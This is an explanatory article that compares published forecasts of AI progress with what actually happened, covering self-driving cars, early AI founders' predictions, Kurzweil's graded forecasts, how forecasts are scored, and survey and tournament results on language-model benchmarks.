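# Published forecasts of AI progress compared with what was achieved and what companies shipped

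## What is being forecast, and how is a forecast scored?

A forecast of AI progress is a claim about what AI will be able to do by a given date, or what companies and customers will do with it by then. Researchers, professional forecasters, company executives and scenario writers publish these forecasts, and investors and governments use them to plan. Many people think technologists expect new abilities too early and underestimate how long companies take to turn them into products. Checking this requires first settling which event each forecast refers to and how to score it.

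Driverless cars show how many years can separate the events that might count as a forecast coming true. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns and his team at the Bundeswehr University in Munich had a van drive itself along 20 kilometres of public freeway at 90 kilometres an hour, with people inside keeping their hands off the controls. The roboticist Rodney Brooks describes this drive in a January 2018 post of dated predictions. He adds that cars with nobody in them had appeared on public roads only in the previous few weeks, when Waymo, formerly Google's car project, began running them in Phoenix. By 2025 Waymo served passengers in five major American cities. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), Brooks puts Waymo's licensed fleet in San Francisco at about 4,000 vehicles, which he calls tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

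| Stage | What it means | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What a system can do when tested, whether or not anyone can buy it | Freeway driving by 1987; public roads with nobody aboard by late 2017 |
| Demonstration | A showing of a capability under conditions the developer chose | The Munich van's 20 kilometres |
| Release | The date on which outside customers can use a product | Passenger service in five major US cities by 2025 |
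| Adoption | The share of people or firms that use a released product | Still small in San Francisco in 2026 |
| Economic effect | A change in output, jobs or prices across an economy | Decades away, if Brooks is right about how long such changes take |

Suppose someone in 1985 had predicted a car driving itself on a public road by 1990 and driverless taxis for paying customers by 2000. The capability forecast would have come true three years early, and the release forecast about two decades late. Few forecasters give separate dates for capability and release. Brooks did in 2018, for a robot that can find its way around almost any American home. He expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035, as he restates in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

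### Brooks's four time scales

Brooks thinks people get dates wrong because they jump between processes that run at very different speeds. He writes that new research ideas take ten to twenty years to reach solid laboratory demonstrations, and some take much longer. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a computational model of the neuron in 1943, but deep neural networks did not displace older methods of labelling images until 2012. Once a technique works in the laboratory, major improvements can follow every six months or so.

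Hype changes even faster, though he gives no figure for it. San Francisco's buses carried no advertisements for "AI agents" in mid-2025, and a year later he could hardly find a bus without one. Deployment at scale, the move from a solidly engineered product to mass use, typically takes 20 years or more for software and longer for hardware. Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment, as with electrification or shipping containers. Anyone who expects deployment to keep pace with the gold rush's six-monthly improvements will forecast it decades too early.

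A reader objected under the post that these cycles seem to be getting shorter, especially with generative AI, and perhaps now take 10 years instead of 20 to 50. Brooks partly agrees, since an extra copy of a program costs nothing to make, but he replied that everyone in his examples had also thought their own time was different. That is a fair warning about wishful thinking, but it isn't evidence about whether the cycles are getting shorter. Brooks also chose the cases behind his durations and decided when each one starts and ends. He gives Linux, the free operating system begun in 1991, about 20 years because he counts up to Microsoft's adoption of it in 2012.

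Brooks gives stronger evidence in his 2018 post. Engineers had defined IPv6, a new internet addressing standard, by 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses. In 2014, 99% of traffic still used the old standard. The switch was technically possible, but operators found workarounds and put it off. Opening a chatbot in a browser takes far less work than moving a network to IPv6, so chatbots may well spread faster than anything on Brooks's list, while firms reorganise as slowly as before. In that case the reader would be right about first use and Brooks would be right about deployment, which for him includes businesses rebuilding their work around the software.

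### Who makes the forecasts

Some forecasts come from researchers in the field who answer a questionnaire, often only once. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. These respondents know the technology but were not selected for their skill at prediction. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander suspects that many respondents to an earlier survey had never thought about its questions in those terms.

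Superforecasters are people with a measured record of good forecasts on short-range questions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock gave them the name, and most of them work outside AI. Some take part in Metaculus, a website where, unlike in an opinion poll, every question should have a checkable answer and every participant builds a track record. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a recurring survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which tracks superforecasters alongside AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

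Company leaders know things about their own systems that outsiders do not, but they also raise money and hire staff based on their predictions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of AI laboratory heads' claims about imminent superintelligence.

Scenario writers lay out a dated story in which each development leads to the next. A grader can compare the story's speed with that of real events, and the ratio is called the pace multiplier. Some scenario writers also enter scored forecasting contests. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the scenario-writing group AI Futures Project, lists several of the group's staff among 413 entrants in one such contest.

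Public forecasts are a biased sample of what all these people believe. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons why early dates for human-level AI are stated and recorded more often than late ones. One is that people tend to voice beliefs they think others do not hold. AI Impacts estimates that these biases make the median prediction in public statements less than a decade earlier than the median in surveys. A collection of quotations will therefore probably give earlier dates than a survey, even if the underlying opinions are identical.

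### The forms a dated forecast takes

A median date is the year by which a forecaster thinks an event has a 50% chance of having happened. A single median can hardly be proved wrong, because the forecaster expects the event to come later half the time, but a batch of medians can be. If most of the events happen after their medians, the forecasters expected them too soon, and if most happen before, they expected them too late.

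Some surveys also ask for a range of dates. In the 2016 survey of AI researchers that Levermore (2023) later scored, respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The median answers for writing good Python code were 3, 10 and 20 years. A scorer can use the 10% and 90% dates to check for overconfidence. About one event in five should fall outside the range between them, so if half do, the ranges were too narrow.

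A forecast that gives a probability by a date, such as "60% by 2030", can be scored once that date passes. However, the score doesn't reflect how far off the forecast was. An event that happens in January 2031 counts the same as one that never happens.

Brooks prefers to forecast that an event will happen "no earlier than" (NET) a given year. His *Predictions Scorecard* counts "NET 2019" as accurate if the event had not happened by the end of 2018, so such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens earlier than the stated year. A forecast of "NET 2028" would be right if the event came in 2029, in 2060 or never. Brooks had predicted that people would get to Mars, using supplies landed there beforehand, no earlier than 2032, and that there would be a permanent colony no earlier than 2036. In July 2026 he called both dates wildly optimistic and guessed that he would still be able to check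 them off as "not wrong".

A "no earlier than" (NET) date works as a warning against hype, but it is weak evidence that the forecaster knew when something would happen. Adding a "by" date fixes this. Brooks predicted that suborbital tourist flights would start running more than once a week no earlier than 2022 and by 2026. Both companies offering these flights have since paused them, so the NET part of the forecast holds, and Brooks concedes that the "by" part was too optimistic.

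### The Brier score

Forecasts that give probabilities can be scored more finely, usually with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, this is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The results are averaged over all the questions, and a lower score is better.

A forecaster who says 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Suppose the forecaster says 70% on each of ten questions and seven of the events happen. The average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21, which is only slightly better (lower) than 0.25, even though the forecasts match the real frequency exactly. If the forecaster had said 90% each time, the average would have been (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, no better than always saying 50%.

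A score means little apart from its questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow should impress nobody, so the useful comparison is between forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 on a Forecasting Research Institute leaderboard as of October 2025. The gap between those scores is informative, but comparing either one with a score from a survey about AI milestones would not be.

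Squaring also removes the direction of the error. A 70% forecast of something that doesn't happen scores 0.49, and so does a 30% forecast of something that does, although the first was too high and the second too low. Anyone testing whether technologists expect too much too soon has to count overestimates and underestimates separately for each subject. Forecasts in a Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy analysed had no overall bias in either direction, but they were too low for progress on benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks used to compare AI systems), too high for computing power and the number of research papers, and slightly too high for economic indicators.

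Date forecasts must be converted to probabilities before they can be scored this way, and the method of conversion affects the score. Levermore looked at what had become feasible 5.5 years after the 2016 survey. For Python code, the surveyed researchers had forecast a 10% chance within 3 years and a 50% chance within 10. Levermore rounded down to 10% and judged that the milestone had happened, which gave the researchers a penalty of 0.81. A straight line between the two dates would have given them about 24% and a penalty of 0.57. Levermore acknowledges that his rounding is unfair to them.

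### Forecasts that have not come due

If an event has not happened by October 2026, a forecast that it would happen in 2025 is already wrong. A forecast of 2040 can't yet be shown wrong, even if the event will happen in 2030 and the forecast will prove ten years too late. So among pending events, the only forecasts known to be wrong are those that were too early.

Counting only events that have already happened distorts the results in the opposite direction, because a question with a long horizon has an answer today only if the event came quickly. Charles Dillon reviewed the AI questions on Metaculus for the research group Rethink Priorities in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*. He found 41 questions asking when something would happen, of which seven had been settled. Six of the seven events had come earlier than predicted, but given the distortion toward early events,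 that doesn't prove forecasters were too cautious.

Dillon then checked how many of all 41 questions the forecasters had expected to be settled by that point. On the eleven questions where they had given at least a 25% chance, their probabilities implied at least 5.75 events, and four happened. The forecasters had seemed cautious, but now looked slightly overconfident that events would happen. The numbers are small, and one disputed question would weaken the result, but the reversal came entirely from counting the pending questions.

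Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, isolated the effect by simulating a forecaster who knew the true probability of each of 100,000 events. When he checked the forecasts against the outcomes before all the deadlines had passed, the probabilities appeared systematically too low. In real Metaculus data covering 2,018 events, only 35 had been settled before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the observed frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points.

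Lehmann's remedy is to leave out every forecast whose deadline has not passed, even if the answer is already known. It would be better still if forecasters gave a probability for each year, so that the years already past could be scored at any time. Grouping events by how long they actually took does not help because, as *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) cautions, it fills one group with surprisingly early events and the other with surprisingly late ones.

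### How wording decides the result

Scoring a forecast requires agreement on whether the event happened. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* uses the example of a question about whether Waymo will "expand" to London. One grader might say yes as soon as Waymo announces the plan, another when the company gets permission to test its cars there, and a third only when it carries its first customer, perhaps months later. Overly precise criteria also cause problems. Dillon describes a Metaculus question on which a system met the technical specification, but nobody had submitted the work to a journal, which the question also required.

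The 2016 survey asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. Outsiders can see only what laboratories have done and disclosed. Levermore scored the forecasts on that basis and says he probably undercounted the feasible tasks.

In the same survey, some forecasts also changed with the wording of the question. The researchers' median forecast for when unaided machines could accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2061, but their median for when machines could do the same for every occupation was 2138. Alexander takes the 77-year gap as a sign that many respondents were making up an answer on the spot. Answers also changed when the question asked for the probability by a given date instead of the date for a given probability. When asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance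 of an AI that could write a top-forty song, respondents said 10 years, but when asked for the chance within 10 years, they said 27.5%. Levermore checked ten such pairs and found that the probability wording gave later forecasts in five, the same in three and earlier ones in two.

A summary of a result can misstate what was forecast. *Introducing LEAP*, the announcement of the expert panel, gave a 28% chance of a slow-progress scenario. A commenter objected that the panellists had actually estimated the chance that this scenario would match reality best of the three they were offered. The difference matters because the best match of three can still be a poor description of what happens.

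A forecast's score also depends on who scores it. Brooks, who scores his own forecasts, predicted in 2018 that taxis operating without any human help would not reach 50 major American cities before 2028. He now counts services in which a remote operator can step in, though not cars with a safety driver in the front. This change counts against him because it makes it easier for driverless taxis to reach 50 cities before his date. In the post where he relaxes the definition, he also notes that three separate crews support Waymo's cars, and he counts as accurate some predictions where what was delivered differs from what everyone had promised.

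## Did early AI researchers and futurists expect too much too soon?

AI's reputation for missed dates comes largely from a few claims that its founders made between 1957 and 1970. These very able people misjudged a new field, but the machines, methods and forecasters have all changed since then. Most of the claims were about what AI would be able to do and barely addressed when anyone would sell a product.

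### What the founders predicted

In November 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, gave a speech he had written with his colleague Allen Newell. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the speech's four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. Computers would also prove an important new mathematical theorem and write music that critics considered to have real aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or statements about them.

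IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so the first prediction took 40 years to come true instead of ten, a pace multiplier of 0.25. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, showed well before the deadline that the theorem prediction was also in doubt. A leading researcher had praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed. The theorem was the elementary one that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, and Dreyfus traced the "new" proof to Pappus, around the year 300.

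The music prediction is hard to score. In the same speech, Simon said that a competent judge already found music by a computer at the University of Illinois aesthetically interesting, so a generous grader could have called the prediction nearly fulfilled when Simon made it.

Simon also famously predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". People often date this prediction to 1965, the year of his book *The shape of automation for men and management*, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, dates it to 1960. The prediction was wrong whichever date is used. In the same passage, though, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face, so Muehlhauser doubts that Simon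 was predicting human-level AI.

This defence is only partial. Comparative advantage determines which jobs it pays to automate, and people can have it even in jobs that machines can do. Simon made two forecasts. His forecast of what machines would be capable of failed badly, while his forecast of which jobs they would take over was much more cautious and is rarely quoted.

Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" few parts of the intellect would remain beyond machines and the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is thirty years, this should have happened by 1997, when the most celebrated AI system was a chess computer. In 2020, Conversable Economist still described machines as a considerable distance from handling the full range of human problems.

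An even bolder forecast attributed to Minsky probably shouldn't count against him. *Life* magazine quoted him in 1970 as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a rebuttal. Muehlhauser thinks there are good reasons to distrust the article, which misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". The reporter also wrote that many other researchers had told him it would take fifteen years, but that claim comes from the same article.

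The mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts are better documented. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he expected machines to take over the hardest problems of science in 1978. By 1970 his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" was 1994, give or take ten years. If the last two forecasts describe roughly the same event, his predicted date moved 16 years later in eight years.

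### Why the first successes misled people

Many of the founders' errors started from real results. Machine translation researchers built working mechanical dictionaries early on, and many concluded that a complete translation system would soon follow. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, whom Dreyfus quotes, explained that they had solved many problems quickly, but these were the simplest ones, and the few that remained were very hard. By the mid-1960s, five American government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on the work.

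Some early researchers made a similar mistake about chess. They believed that a program able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought, so they saw progress in chess as progress towards general intelligence. Deep Blue eventually played great chess but did not have general intelligence.

Muehlhauser finds that this kind of optimism had mostly ended by about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was about "expert systems", programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs, some of which made money. One saved Digital Equipment Corporation an estimated $40 million a year by helping to configure computer orders. AI researchers coined the term "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of that boom, to warn that expectations were too high. The popular story that AI researchers have promised human-level machines every decade since the 1950s is therefore wrong about at least two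 decades.

### Dreyfus's opposite mistake

Dreyfus wrote his critique as a consultant to the RAND Corporation, a research institute where Newell and Simon led the AI work. According to Brey (2001), RAND published it over their objections. Dreyfus reported that Newell and Simon's chess program had lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960 and that, two years before Simon's deadline, no program could play even amateur chess. He was right that the deadline would be missed.

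Dreyfus went further, however, and argued that intelligent activity came in four types, two of which would need an entirely different sort of computer for major progress. Seymour Papert replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that Dreyfus had placed the limit for chess programs just beyond what already existed. A machine then beat Dreyfus himself while one of his papers was in press. Papert worked on AI at MIT and his memo is furious, so it isn't a neutral account of what Dreyfus believed. But his objection to how Dreyfus framed the chess question has aged very well. Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when the useful question was how well they played and how much better they would play with a thousand or a million times the capacity.

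Deep Blue was a digital computer, so chess did not need the entirely different sort of machine. Dreyfus's judgement of chess was better than Simon's over ten years but worse over forty. His error can't be measured in years, because a claim about what machines cannot do has no date. Although Dreyfus was wrong about how far computers would get at chess, Muehlhauser, who had expected to be unimpressed, concluded that Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

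### Is AI always twenty years away?

A handful of famous quotations can't show what forecasters usually say. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) draws on a larger collection, compiled by two researchers at the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with advanced AI. They searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for something like human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He used the middle of a range, the year by which such AI was given a 50% chance, or the median when a source reported several experts.

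They tested two popular theories. One is that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That counts against the theory, but it doesn't show that forecasters avoid dates within their own lifetimes, because a 30-year-old who expects AI to arrive when they are 50 would count against it too.

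The other theory, that AI is always predicted to be 15 to 25 years away, fit the data better. Of the 95 predictions, 34 (36%) put it 16 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala call this weak evidence that experts prefer this range, and 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They suspect that recent forecasts have the same biases. But the failure of a 1960 forecast for 1980 does not make a 2011 forecast for 2031 wrong, even though their graph plots both at 20 years.

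The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012), that experts and non-experts make indistinguishable predictions, rests on a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) explains that the data had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording whether a prediction relied on expert authority, which put Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and I. J. Good in both groups. They agreed that the finding was an error, and Armstrong then regrouped the predictions by who had made them.

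| Who made the prediction | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Armstrong warns that the data are very sparse, but the people trying to build general AI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict that it would arrive soon. They might know more about it, or they might have chosen the work because they already expected it to succeed soon. These figures don't show which explanation is right.

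The collection also relies heavily on a few sources. Muehlhauser sorted an edited version with 65 forecasts and found that about 70% came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and 23 from one man's series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. Only three dated from between 1971 and 1992, so the collection can hardly show that forecasters have *always* put AI twenty years away.

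### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019

The predictions of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil are easier to grade, because in 1999 he published long lists of them for specific years. Armstrong organised the grading on the forum LessWrong. The predictions for 2009 were roughly half right and half wrong, which Armstrong thought was pretty good for predictions made ten years ahead.

For 2019 he split the text into 105 statements and asked for volunteers, and 34 people returned grades. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the combined results:

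| Grade | Share of grades |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

About a quarter of the grades for 2019 were favourable, compared with roughly half for 2009. It makes sense that twenty-year predictions did worse than ten-year ones. But these are all one author's predictions, and the two sets differed in subject as well as in how far ahead they looked. Predictions about virtual reality received many of the unfavourable grades for 2019.

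The failed forecasts also combine claims about what technology could do with claims about how widely people would use it. Kurzweil wrote that by 2019 phone calls would "routinely" include three-dimensional images projected through displays worn on the eyes, and that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be "widely available". A laboratory prototype would not have made either statement true. A grader would have to rewrite the statements to determine whether Kurzweil was wrong about the technology or its adoption.

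The grades also depend on how the predictions are read. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil*, the post that graded the 2009 predictions, pointed out that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently, and that they could also disagree about whether "X is Y" means always, usually or at least once. The same commenter argued that misunderstandings work against Kurzweil, because readers who mistake his meaning are effectively grading a random prediction, and most random predictions are false. This could reasonably explain a few unfavourable grades, but it would take a great many misunderstandings to explain why two-thirds of the grades for 2019 were unfavourable.

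### Forgotten forecasts and vague ones

People remember Simon's chess prediction partly because it failed so clearly. If most of his contemporaries were more careful, the famous cases exaggerate how wrong the field was. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no indication of how soon human-level AI might come, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write about it. Some prominent people disagreed with the optimists. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came. At a 1961 panel, John Pierce of Bell Labs, who said he was no expert on computers, told John McCarthy, a founder of AI, that he was not at all converted. When Minsky later offered bets on what computers would eventually do, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait.

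The best evidence on this question is a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, which Muehlhauser reproduces. Of those who answered, 27% expected computers to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. Only about a quarter were as optimistic as Simon or Minsky, but more than half expected human-level AI by 2022, which was too soon. The survey followed several years of disappointments, so opinion in 1957 may have been more hopeful.

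Vague forecasts leave another gap in the record. Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* examined the accuracy of past forecasts at ranges of ten years or more and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them, in part because they were often too imprecise to judge. Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes describes a wide search for systematic evidence on futurists that ended with much the same complaint. It is therefore risky to calculate a general failure rate from the forecasts that can be scored, because it would include Simon's failed chess prediction, which named an event and a deadline, but leave out promises of "great advances in the coming decades."

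## How well did surveys and forecasting tournaments predict AI capabilities?

Surveys and forecasting tournaments leave a better record than famous quotations because their organisers ask many people the same question and keep all the answers. Most of the AI questions that can now be checked were about capability, meaning whether a system could do some task or how high it would score on a benchmark. Since 2021, forecasters have mostly underestimated language models, the programs behind chatbots, though they did overestimate robots and game-playing programs. This record does not fit well with the belief that technologists expect capabilities too early.

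### A good total with two opposite errors inside it

AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four surveys of AI researchers, from 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. More of the 2016 survey's forecasts have come due because it is the oldest. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 results, acknowledged that political experts had done worse than crude statistical extrapolation in a long-running study. It suggested AI researchers might do better, because progress in many technical fields follows regular trends and pooling many people's guesses removes some of the error.

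In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, Levermore (2023) judged that ten of 32 milestones had become feasible. The surveyed researchers' forecasts had implied about nine. He first gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.19. After he changed his mind about two milestones, beating the best StarCraft players and explaining a program's moves in a game, the total stayed at ten but the score worsened to 0.21.

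| Change to every forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.26 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times as fast | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 0.29 |

Any of these shifts would have made the forecasts worse, so by Levermore's count the researchers had no general tendency to expect milestones too early or too late. But that count is uncertain, with a 90% range of 7 to 15 milestones reached, and at the top of that range the researchers would clearly have expected milestones too late.

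The researchers got the total right but showed very little skill at picking which milestones would come first. Someone who gave every milestone the same 28% chance would also have expected nine to be met, and would have scored 0.22. Levermore judges their skill more favorably, because shuffling their forecasts at random among the milestones gave a worse score of 0.31. But he shuffled only once, and a shuffled forecast is easy to beat because it attaches confident predictions to the wrong tasks.

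The researchers gave eight milestones at least an even chance of becoming feasible in time, but four did not: StarCraft, the game Angry Birds, Atari games after 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry. They had given Angry Birds a 90% chance within six years. Of the 24 milestones they thought less likely than not, six became feasible in time. Four of these involved language or code: transcribing speech, writing Python and answering two kinds of open-ended factual question. The others were explaining moves in a game and turning a photograph into video. These six account for about 70% of the total penalty. Levermore's harsh rounding doesn't explain the overall result, because interpolating linearly between the researchers' dates gives a score of about 0.22.

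Robots and most games therefore came later than the researchers expected and language came sooner, and the two errors cancelled out in the total.

### Language models beat the forecasts

AI Impacts repeated the survey in mid-2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence found that the researchers' forecasts were less accurate this time. They expected some milestones to take years, including writing an essay for a high school history class and answering easily googled but open-ended questions better than an expert. The newsletter counts ChatGPT and GPT-4 as having reached both within months. Levermore was stricter and in February 2023 marked the essay milestone as not yet reached, but GPT-4 came out the next month.

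Superforecasters underestimated AI progress on two of the benchmarks in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran on the forecasting site Hypermind in mid-2021. The first was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects. The best score at the time was 44%, and the superforecasters expected 57% by June 2022, but the result was 68%. The second was MATH, a set of problems from high school competitions, on which the best model had scored about 7% in January 2021. They expected about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the result was 50%.

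Steinhardt had expected even slower progress on MATH than the other forecasters did. His forecasts were better in the second round, when he predicted the July 2023 scores a year ahead. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his range and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to the middle. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, rates Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd as the best calibrated forecasters in his experiment. Its rating of Steinhardt must rest mainly on the second round.

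The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from June to October 2022. It included 169 superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear war, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what happened in AI. QuALITY is a test of reading long passages, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is the leading contest for school students.

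| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters were further off. Unlikely events do happen, and these four outcomes are not independent, because a better language model can raise all of them at once. Still, forecasters who gave what happened a 9.7% chance had a poor understanding of how language models were developing.

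Both groups may have underestimated AI progress partly because they underestimated how much companies would spend on training, which would have led them to expect smaller gains. According to Planned Obsolescence, they expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost around $100–180 million. The newsletter's own guess in 2023 was that a training run would cost more than $1 billion by 2025.

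### Too low on test scores, too high elsewhere

In the same tournament, forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the specialists' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The superforecasters expected machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes in 2024, and the specialists expected 0.60 million. The machines captured 0.01 million.

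The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate, which made the specialists more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate. Across all 38 questions, the two groups scored almost the same.

These results don't show that people underestimate capability and overestimate deployment, because they compare AI with other technologies rather than AI's abilities with AI's own deployment. The carbon capture question did measure deployment, and the hydrogen question measured a cost that depends on building real plants, but neither question was about AI.

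Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules: predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both.

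That result covers all 38 questions, so it doesn't mean that extrapolating past trends would have predicted the AI scores. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset", published in January 2021, predicted from the trend that substantial progress would need new algorithms, because accuracy was rising so slowly as models grew. A no-change forecast for MATH would also have been very inaccurate.

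The Metaculus tournament that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned in 2019 had a similar split between benchmarks and other measures. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Open Philanthropy (2023) found the forecasts only slightly better than chance. It used a log score, which is higher when a forecaster puts more probability near the true answer and zero when the probability is spread evenly over the whole range. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for questions of this type across all of Metaculus, and about 30% of them scored zero or lower.

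When these forecasts were too optimistic, they were usually far too optimistic. The result fell in the bottom tenth of the forecast range more often than between there and the middle. Forecasts made about two years ahead were no worse than those made less than a year ahead.

Forecasters overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, but this is weak evidence that AI's wider effects fell short of expectations. One computing question used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations and do little AI work. Counts of new papers over six months depend heavily on when conferences set their deadlines. Most of the questions closed before ChatGPT's release or very soon after it. In a smaller Metaculus tournament from 2019 and 2020, top forecasters and AI safety specialists showed no bias on 34 questions and scored much better, at 1.77 on those that asked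 for a number. In Metaculus's own check of 152 AI questions, its forecasters did clearly better than chance but worse than their average on other subjects.

### Forecasting a single year

By 2025 the errors in benchmark forecasts had shrunk, at least among people who followed AI closely. The AI Digest asked its readers and followers to predict where several measures would stand at the end of that year, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the 421 responses. About three-quarters of the respondents had some experience in AI, though most of those had five years or less. The respondents were self-selected and very bullish, and half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

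| Benchmark | Best score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

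These forecasts were good for a year in which scores changed so much. The median FrontierMath forecast, 40%, was nearly perfect because it combined answers given before and after OpenAI's o3 model jumped to about 24% on that benchmark. People who answered before the news were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

Forecasts for Cybench scores were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen of the forecasters and suggests two reasons. Some forecasters thought the benchmark was hard and did not extend the existing trend. Many others thought companies would avoid reporting high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests looks dangerous and attracts scrutiny. This second group was forecasting both what models could do and what companies would publish, and may have been wrong only about the latter.

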